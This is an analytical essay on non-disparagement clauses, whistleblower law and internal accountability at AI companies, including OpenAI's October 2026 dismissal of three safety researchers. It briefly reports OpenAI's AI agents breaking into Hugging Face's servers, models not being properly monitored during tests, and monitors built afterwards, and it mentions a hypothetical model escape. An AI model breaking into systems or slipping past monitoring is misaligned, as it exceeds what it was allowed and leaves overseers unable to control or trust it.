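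She might have more trouble if the disaster is unlikely. The law covers a danger that has happened, is happening or "is likely" to happen. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal read "likely" in a related part of the law as meaning more probable than not. A company could argue that a 5% chance of a model escaping is well below that threshold. She could reply that exposing people to a 5% chance of serious injury already endangers them. That seems the better reading, but a tribunal might not agree.

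Protection also depends on whom she tells. The conditions are easiest to meet if she tells her employer. She can also go to a regulator on an official list if she reasonably believes that the matter is within its remit and that her information is substantially true. If she goes to a newspaper, she must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must show that going to the press was reasonable. Normally she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious matters.

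The clause can still restrict a lot of criticism. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a protected disclosure needs enough factual content to show the wrongdoing or danger. The law would probably not protect a former DeepMind researcher who wrote, without revealing any facts, that Google should not sell AI to armed forces or that the company's safety culture was complacent. Both are ordinary opinions in a public debate, and either could breach a promise not to criticise Google.

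Liguori's criticism falls somewhere in between. She says Google's own staff and an outside consultancy warned the company that Project Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations. This is factual information, and British law can protect a disclosure about lawbreaking abroad. She would still need to show that she reasonably believed it revealed a breach of a legal obligation, and that she was right to go to the press. Her description of her work as "building the nice face of the devil" would be harder to defend as a disclosure of information.

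Another DeepMind engineer in London has brought a claim that may test part of this law. He distributed flyers in the company's offices accusing Google of supplying military AI to forces committing genocide, and emailed colleagues about its decision to drop a pledge on weapons and surveillance. He argues this made him a whistleblower, according to BHRRC's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. Google disputes his account and says he resigned. His claim concerns the loss of his job, so winning it might not settle what former employees can say publicly.

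### The UK government's November 2026 proposals

On 24 November 2026, three weeks after the Post's report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced new limits on NDAs in Britain. From January 2027, victims of crime who have signed an NDA will be able to speak to anyone they choose, including the media. Confidentiality clauses in new agreements between workers and employers will be void where they would silence someone who has experienced or seen harassment at work, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026).

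The workplace change brings part of the Employment Rights Act 2025 into effect eight months earlier than the September 2027 date expected in Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. The act voids terms that stop a worker from speaking about harassment, discrimination or the employer's response to either, as CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes* explains. Thompsons' *Non-Disclosure Agreements* adds that these terms include non-disparagement clauses.

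Some "excepted agreements" will remain valid. The government has consulted on what conditions they must meet and whom a worker could still tell, such as a lawyer or doctor. It also asked whether to extend the law to agency workers and the self-employed, according to the UK government's *Non disclosure agreements factsheet*. AI companies use many contractors, so the decision could affect some of the people who test their models.

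These changes will do almost nothing for a DeepMind researcher who wants to warn the public about a dangerous model. They concern harassment, discrimination and crimes against the person speaking, and the employment provisions do not apply to agreements already signed. If she joined in 2023, she will still have the same lifetime clause in February 2027. A colleague who joins that month will be free to describe harassment in the office, but the new rules will not help him describe a failed safety test.

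Wynn-Williams welcomed Burnham's announcement but asked him to make the ban retrospective and to protect people who raise concerns about AI. She argued that Parliament, the press and the courts are outside the companies, while "the people who know are on the inside". A retrospective law would address the main complaint at DeepMind. One objection is that it would also cancel promises of silence that some employees freely made in exchange for money, perhaps a large settlement, and Parliament would have to decide whether they could keep the money. This objection is weak when an employee had to accept the clause to get a job, because the employer didn't pay her separately for her silence.

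The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which disciplines solicitors in England and Wales, may have a broader effect. Its chief executive, Sarah Rapson, said after the announcement that a client's interests never justify silencing people with a legitimate issue to raise. That principle covers more than harassment. A company's lawyers may hesitate to draft a clause that could damage their careers, even if the company would pay nothing for using it.

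### Studies of workers' contracts

The DeepMind dispute shows that some people feel intimidated, but it can't show how much a clause changes behaviour across a whole workforce. The closest evidence comes from economists' studies of other kinds of employees.

In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. They compared how reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, changed in those three states and elsewhere. After the laws passed, employers' average ratings fell, and reviewers became less likely to withhold details about themselves. Broad NDAs had apparently been keeping some negative information off the site.

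The fall in ratings is good evidence that contracts silence people, because the laws probably did not make the companies worse. The change in what reviewers revealed about themselves also matters, because a clause may push criticism into anonymous channels instead of stopping it, as happened with the two DeepMind employees who spoke to the Post. Readers then find it harder to judge whether the critic is well informed.

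But the study measured the effect of changing the law, so it does not isolate the effect of a clause that was already void. Some reviewers may have spoken up because they had gained a real legal right. The three states also passed their laws soon after the #MeToo movement began, when attitudes to workplace secrecy were changing quickly. Comparing them with other states reduces this problem but may not remove it. An anonymous review of a bad manager also carries much less risk than a signed article about a dangerous AI model.

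Research on non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join a rival after leaving, addresses void clauses more directly. For *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Starr, J. J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed about 11,500 people in the American labour force. Employees who had signed a non-compete were less likely to change jobs, even in states such as California, where courts generally refuse to enforce these agreements. They often gave the agreement as a reason for turning down an offer from a competitor.

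The survey suggests that a void contract can change what people do, but it can't prove it. Employers may ask for non-competes mainly from workers who would have stayed anyway, and people may misremember why they refused an offer. If an unenforceable clause can stop someone from taking a better-paid job, which is a private decision, it could probably also stop someone from publicly criticising a former employer, which usually pays nothing.

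In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024), Prescott and Starr later found that employees with unenforceable non-competes tended to think a court would enforce them. Telling some employees what the law actually was changed their beliefs and what they expected to do, but it did not entirely stop them from considering the agreement when deciding whether to take a new job.

Judging by that result, Google's assurance that it won't enforce a clause should make some staff more willing to speak, but others will probably still hesitate while the clause remains in their contracts. The experiment asked people about future decisions, though, and they might act differently if they faced a real offer or had a real warning to give.

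No public survey appears to have measured how many AI company employees have withheld a safety concern because of a contract. Such a survey would be hard to do well, since the people who are most afraid might not answer. Suppose 150 of 1,000 employees replied, and 60 of them said that a clause had kept them quiet. That would be 40% of the replies, but the share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on how many of the other 850 had also held back. An anonymous survey with a high response rate would be far more useful than a larger one that most staff ignored.

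### Researchers who spoke anyway

AI researchers often seem to criticise their employers, which is the obvious objection to the chilling effect. Liguori resigned publicly, and Biddle published an account of the resignation the next day in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). The BBC spoke to several tech workers who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were leaving it, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). The A.V. Club also mentions recent resignations over safety at OpenAI and Anthropic.

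One of the most detailed accounts is Alex Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Turner proposed restrictions on military use of Google's AI and sent them to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed them to senior policy staff. Google signed a Pentagon contract anyway, and Turner left. In the essay, Turner describes internal discussions and accuses powerful people of failing, the kind of criticism that a lifetime ban would be expected to prevent.

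These cases show that some people speak out despite non-disparagement clauses, so the public does hear something from inside AI companies. They also suggest that the penalty people fear is often smaller than the one in the $2 million example, or that some people care enough about speaking out to accept it.

The cases are much weaker evidence that the clauses have no effect. Some of the critics may never have signed one. Turner, for instance, is not known to have had the London clause. Much of the criticism of Google concerned military contracts that newspapers had already reported, so it does little to show whether staff would reveal a danger the public did not know about.

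A list of critics includes only people who decided to speak, so it doesn't show how many stayed silent. Suppose ten former employees of an AI company criticise it in newspaper interviews. The coverage would be the same whether 12 people had wanted to speak or 500, but in the first case only two stayed silent and the clause had at most a small effect, while in the second 98% stayed silent.

People who speak are also likely to differ from those who don't. They may have more savings, stronger convictions or less need for another job in the industry. Liguori told Ette Media that there is a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries", and urged others to speak out. Her advice might help someone who has overestimated the danger. But a colleague with fewer savings can't tell from her experience whether Google would sue, especially since the assurance came only after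 she had taken the risk.

Google's new contracts could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare former employees who signed the lifetime clause with later hires who did similar work for a similar length of time. If the later hires criticised Google more often after leaving, the clause would be a likely reason for the difference, though public attitudes to AI might also have changed. The comparison would take years, because most of the new hires have only just arrived, and it would be much less informative if Google amended the old contracts before then.

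## What the companies' responses show about internal accountability

Google promised not to enforce its lifetime clause, but only after Sofia Liguori had criticised the company in public. Such a response is evidence about a company's internal accountability, which means that people inside it can raise a problem, have it examined by someone independent of those responsible, and suffer no harm for raising it. If a hotline passes each complaint back to the manager it concerns, staff can raise a problem but nobody independent examines it. Internal accountability also fails if a board investigates a complaint properly but then lets the manager push out the person who made it.

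Four questions help to judge how a company responds when people object to its contracts:

1. Did it act before outsiders exposed the problem, or after?
2. Did it change the contracts, or only promise not to enforce them?
3. Did the change reach people who had already signed?
4. Can outsiders check it?

The timing of a company's response gives some idea of whether it can find its own mistakes. Changing the contract binds future managers, who could otherwise abandon a promise not to enforce it. Former employees often know the most about past problems, so a change that covers only new hires leaves out important witnesses. Outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of any change they can't check.

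### OpenAI's answers to Congress

In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI about its safety practices and its treatment of critics. According to the text published by Senator Schatz's office, they asked the company to describe its policies against retaliation and its whistleblower channels, "and to whom those channels report". The last part is about independence, since executives should not receive complaints about themselves.

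In his reply of 31 July, Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI had updated its documents to match its promise not to cancel vested equity. OpenAI also reached most of the people who had already signed. But it acted only after Vox had exposed the exit papers. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new contracts, so outsiders could not compare them with Kwon's description. Grassley asked for copies on 1 August.

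In another assurance that was hard to check, Kwon wrote that OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, BNN Bloomberg reported. OpenAI made the promise in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on controlling superhuman AI, and many people thought the computing power was for that team. Kwon wrote that it had always been for safety work across the company. Under that interpretation, OpenAI could count many kinds of work towards the 20%, and without published figures nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept the promise.

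By June 2024 OpenAI also had an anonymous hotline for staff, the Integrity Line. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked Altman about it that August, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2024). They also asked about the employee handbook, the board's audit committee and any changes to safety processes after a rushed release. They wanted answers by 22 August, but no reply appears to be public.

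In their letter, Warren and Trahan described a case in which a formal safety process was not enough. They wrote that in 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a version of Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied that the test had happened, and corrected itself only after a former OpenAI employee publicly reported it.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, so an outside lawyer can check what it allows and a dismissed employee can quote it. But nobody can tell from the policy what happens to a report after someone makes it. For example, one company's board committee might examine all 40 reports it receives in a year and uphold 12, while another company with an identical written policy leaves its 40 reports to the managers concerned, who uphold none. Outsiders could see the difference only if the companies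 published figures on how they handled the reports.

### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. On 30 June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied a few days later that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity, and had begun removing them from its standard agreements on 1 June because they conflicted with its mission.

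The difference over equity matters because an employee who refused Anthropic's terms lost only her severance pay and kept the equity she had earned.

Anthropic also did somewhat better on timing. It started removing the terms two weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's, but a month before anyone publicly accused Anthropic of using them. However, it announced the change only after Habryka's post.

For people who had already signed, Anthropic's response was weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI had released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements entirely. McCandlish wrote that people who had signed with Anthropic could say so, and that the company would not enforce the agreement against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. A former Anthropic employee still had to decide whether her criticism counted as a safety concern. If she wrote that managers had exhausted the testing team before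 a launch, the company could have called that a complaint about working conditions.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangers from its models. It promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly or stop them from revealing that the terms existed. Staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously to a designated officer. Outsiders can hold Anthropic to a published policy more easily than to a forum comment. But the company can revise its policy, and a signed release would be much easier for a former employee to rely on in court.

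| Response | Before exposure? | New contracts changed? | People who had already signed | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to August 2024 | No | Yes, according to the company | Most released from the whole promise | Partly, because former staff received the memo |
| Anthropic, June and July 2024 | Before its own exposure, but after OpenAI's | Yes, according to the company | Promise not to enforce over safety concerns | Partly, because signers may speak about the clause |
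| Google, autumn 2026 | No | Yes, for the period after people leave | Promise not to enforce after they leave | Barely, because the assurance was internal |

None of the three companies announced a change before outsiders had started asking about its contracts or a competitor's. That is a poor record, but it covers only contracts. A company with bad exit agreements could still properly handle a researcher's warning about a model.

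### How their reporting policies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, compared seven AI companies in the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that it did so after the press revealed its restrictive terms. The company with the worst known exit contracts was therefore also the most open about how staff could report a concern, and public embarrassment may have led to a real improvement.

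The comparison is out of date in one respect, because SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. They don't have to publish how many reports they receive or how they respond, so outsiders still can't tell which company's channel works best.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what had happened. On 12 September, Altman publicly supported giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff.

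Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' written reasoning readable, so people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Jasmine Wang managed research programmes and had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

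In its first statement, OpenAI said the three staff members had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three had allegedly given company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models. OpenAI did not name the group.

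On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired the researchers after "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also denied that the firings had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but did not give specific reasons or link the firings to METR.

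The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account later that month, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). It described the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, in which messages were set to disappear. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected a leak of model designs.

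The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. Someone leaking secrets would want their messages deleted, but many people who work in security use the disappearing-message setting for all their chats. The setting also deleted the messages that could have cleared the three or confirmed what OpenAI suspected.

### The researchers' denial

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied giving The Information, a technology news site, details of supposed new model designs that are harder to monitor. They wrote that the resulting article had damaged their work. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and wrote that OpenAI had never raised the rumour with them.

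Each of them described a different reason for being fired. Balesni's account of what OpenAI told him comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who all help AI whistleblowers.

| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
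| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details first |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes |

Wang's account does not involve an outside evaluator, though most coverage treats the dismissals as a single event. OpenAI could have been right about one of the three dismissals and wrong about the others.

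The letter's denial is also narrower than it first appears. The three wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outside parties "outside the mandates of our jobs". That does not rule out sharing internal material, and Balesni acknowledged sharing some after editing it. They have since gone further and denied ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

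They also wrote that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. This makes it easier to believe that they acted in good faith, since they could not have followed rules that did not exist yet, but harder for them to show that everything they did was allowed. Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, so he has no document to hold the company to.

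### What METR was there to do

METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate but controlled what it could see. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that METR and Redwood had access for six days, and that critics thought METR got too little time and access.

Members of Congress had made the same complaint before the dismissals. A September letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited new reporting that OpenAI might have limited the independent audit. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) noted that OpenAI had referred him to documents including the METR and Redwood assessments. He was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation and criticised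 OpenAI for not releasing its logs, according to Representative Casar's office (2026). He also thought Anthropic had not been open enough.

An evaluator with six days and incomplete records depends heavily on what employees choose to explain. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that close communication was essential to building trust with the outside groups. OpenAI also had a legitimate interest in limiting what those groups learned, because METR did not need to know the design of an unreleased model unless the design was relevant to the break-in.

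### Whistleblowing, leaking or part of the job

An employee who tells an evaluator something may be whistleblowing, leaking or doing ordinary work, depending mostly on what the company authorised and what the employee shared. If OpenAI made Korbak the contact for an investigation and he sent METR the logs it had asked for, he was doing his job. If he had added the design of an unrelated model, most people would call that a leak, even if he trusted METR to keep it secret. If he had told METR that executives were hiding some of the logs, that would have been whistleblowing in the everyday sense. Nothing published so far shows that he shared such a design or made such a claim.

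US law would probably not protect him in any of these cases, because METR is a private group. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, said that the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, but that this did not necessarily make the firings right.

Bullock makes a good argument that if telling any safety organisation were protected, a company could not reliably keep its model designs confidential. Employees could choose any outside group, including one that was careless with secrets or worked closely with a competitor, and private groups lack a regulator's legal duties.

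His argument is less convincing when the company chose the evaluator itself. Financial auditors are private firms too, and US law forbids the directors and officers of a public company to mislead them, because an audit is of little use if the auditors see only what managers want them to see. Congress could apply the same idea to AI by protecting confidential disclosures to an evaluator the company appointed, if they concern the subject it was appointed to examine. This would cover Korbak's messages to METR about the Hugging Face incident, but not a chat with a researcher elsewhere about an unreleased model's design.

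Although Casar and 19 other House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", the researchers have not based their defence on whistleblowing. They wrote that they were doing their jobs. The politicians' description may attract more sympathy, but it suggests that the three told outsiders something OpenAI wanted to hide, which they deny.

Unclear rules make working with outside evaluators risky even for a careful employee. Suppose a researcher sends an evaluator 200 messages a month, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of including a detail that a strict manager would call sensitive. Over a year, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of her 2,400 messages includes such a detail. If the company treats any such message as grounds for dismissal, it can dismiss almost anyone who works closely with an evaluator, and can choose whom. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI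 to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also protect the company's secrets, since staff would know what to leave out.

### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

In a similar dispute, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. By his account, the leak was a document about preparing for future safety problems, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive.

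Aschenbrenner had also shared a memo criticising OpenAI's security with the board after a major security incident. He says that OpenAI's human-resources department gave him an official warning for this, and that the company later told him the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him again. *OpenAI #8*, a blog post by the commentator thezvi, quotes his account and treats it as damning if true. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

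If Aschenbrenner is right, this case is worse for OpenAI's internal accountability than the October dismissals, because the board is where an employee should be able to take such a concern. But his account of what OpenAI told him remains disputed.

The reason OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, soon after she objected to a product launch, is also disputed. The five disputed dismissals are a good reason to investigate, but they do not prove retaliation. The company gave quite different reasons for them, and no independent party has published findings on any of the five.

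### Who has looked into the October dismissals

OpenAI investigated the three researchers, decided they had broken its rules and announced the result. The researchers then appealed to its Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in 2024 and which included many of its board members, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Directors are more independent than the managers who dismissed the three, though they also have a duty to the company. It is not publicly known whether the committee reviewed the dismissals.

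On 29 October, Casar and the 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November, and no reply appears to be public. As members of the minority party, they could not force OpenAI to answer.

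Authorities with more power are investigating OpenAI, but none has been reported to be examining the dismissals. Nolan writes that California's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over cybersecurity incidents and risks, and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Either inquiry could obtain internal messages that help explain the firings.

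The House Democrats, citing the New York Times, also said that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered Casar's first letter on 31 August, according to Constantin.

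The response to the two employees' warning may be better evidence about internal accountability than the dismissals are. The employees could raise the problem, and nobody has reported that OpenAI punished them for it. But the people who answered them were apparently responsible for the schedule that the warning threatened. In late October, OpenAI announced that its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on a replay of the incident. Monitors built after an incident have the advantage of hindsight, but the result suggests that the employees were right and that the company could have acted on their warning.

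### Drafting errors, confidentiality and real reform

Careless legal drafting explains some of the contract disputes, but not why OpenAI pressed people to sign within seven days or threatened to bar a man from share sales after he had sought legal advice. Anthropic's routine severance clause may have been copied from a template, and OpenAI's equity term dated from 2019, when few outsiders paid attention to the industry.

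Even a genuine mistake can be a sign of weak accountability if it lasts long enough. Every OpenAI employee with equity had a reason to object to the term, but the company kept it for about five years. According to Kwon, staff had noticed the problem before Vox published its story, so OpenAI might eventually have fixed it without press coverage.

Ordinary enforcement of confidentiality explains the October dismissals much better. One of OpenAI's engineers had recently been arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal, and a company would naturally become stricter about its secrets after that. A chip designer who sent unreleased designs to an outside expert would expect to lose her job, even if she had good reasons for sending them.

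To test the confidentiality explanation, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who sent similar details to outsiders. If there were ten, dismissing all of them would support the explanation, while dismissing only the three who worked on safety would count against it. The answer to Casar's question about other dismissals could help, but he would also need to ask about employees who broke the same rules and kept their jobs.

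Koch and his co-authors reject the company's explanation. In their view, OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired three people for allegedly doing so, which shows that AI companies cannot police themselves. OpenAI contradicted itself only if the three shared the kind of information it had promised to share, which nobody outside the dispute can confirm. Koch and his co-authors have stronger evidence about incidents. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. These delays are good evidence that OpenAI is slow to report its own failures, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

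There is also evidence of real reform. OpenAI freed most of its former staff to criticise it and published its policy on raising concerns. In the week of the dismissals, it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. The fired researchers themselves wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and no report suggests that OpenAI punished people for signing it. This suggests that OpenAI did not dismiss the researchers simply for caring about safety.

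Public criticism from inside the industry has also become common. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), relaying an Axios report, describes researchers who publicly criticise their employers' decisions and push executives to adopt stronger safety measures. It also reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers had raised some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies are reluctant to dismiss people who are so hard to recruit. Programme managers and contractors who test models have much less protection, so the freedom of a few famous researchers doesn't show that others can speak as freely.

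The public record also makes internal accountability look worse than it is. If an employee reports a flaw through the hotline and an independent reviewer gets it fixed, newspapers may have nothing to report. If a company resolved 95 of 100 complaints properly but mishandled five that later reached the press, readers would see only the failures. Companies could correct this impression by publishing how many complaints they receive, who examines them and how many they uphold, without identifying anyone.

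OpenAI's next steps with METR should also help show whether the company is reforming or managing its public relations. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit auditors' access. If OpenAI instead gives evaluators the employee-like access that Altman endorsed, along with written rules on what staff may tell them, there will be a much stronger case that the reform is real.
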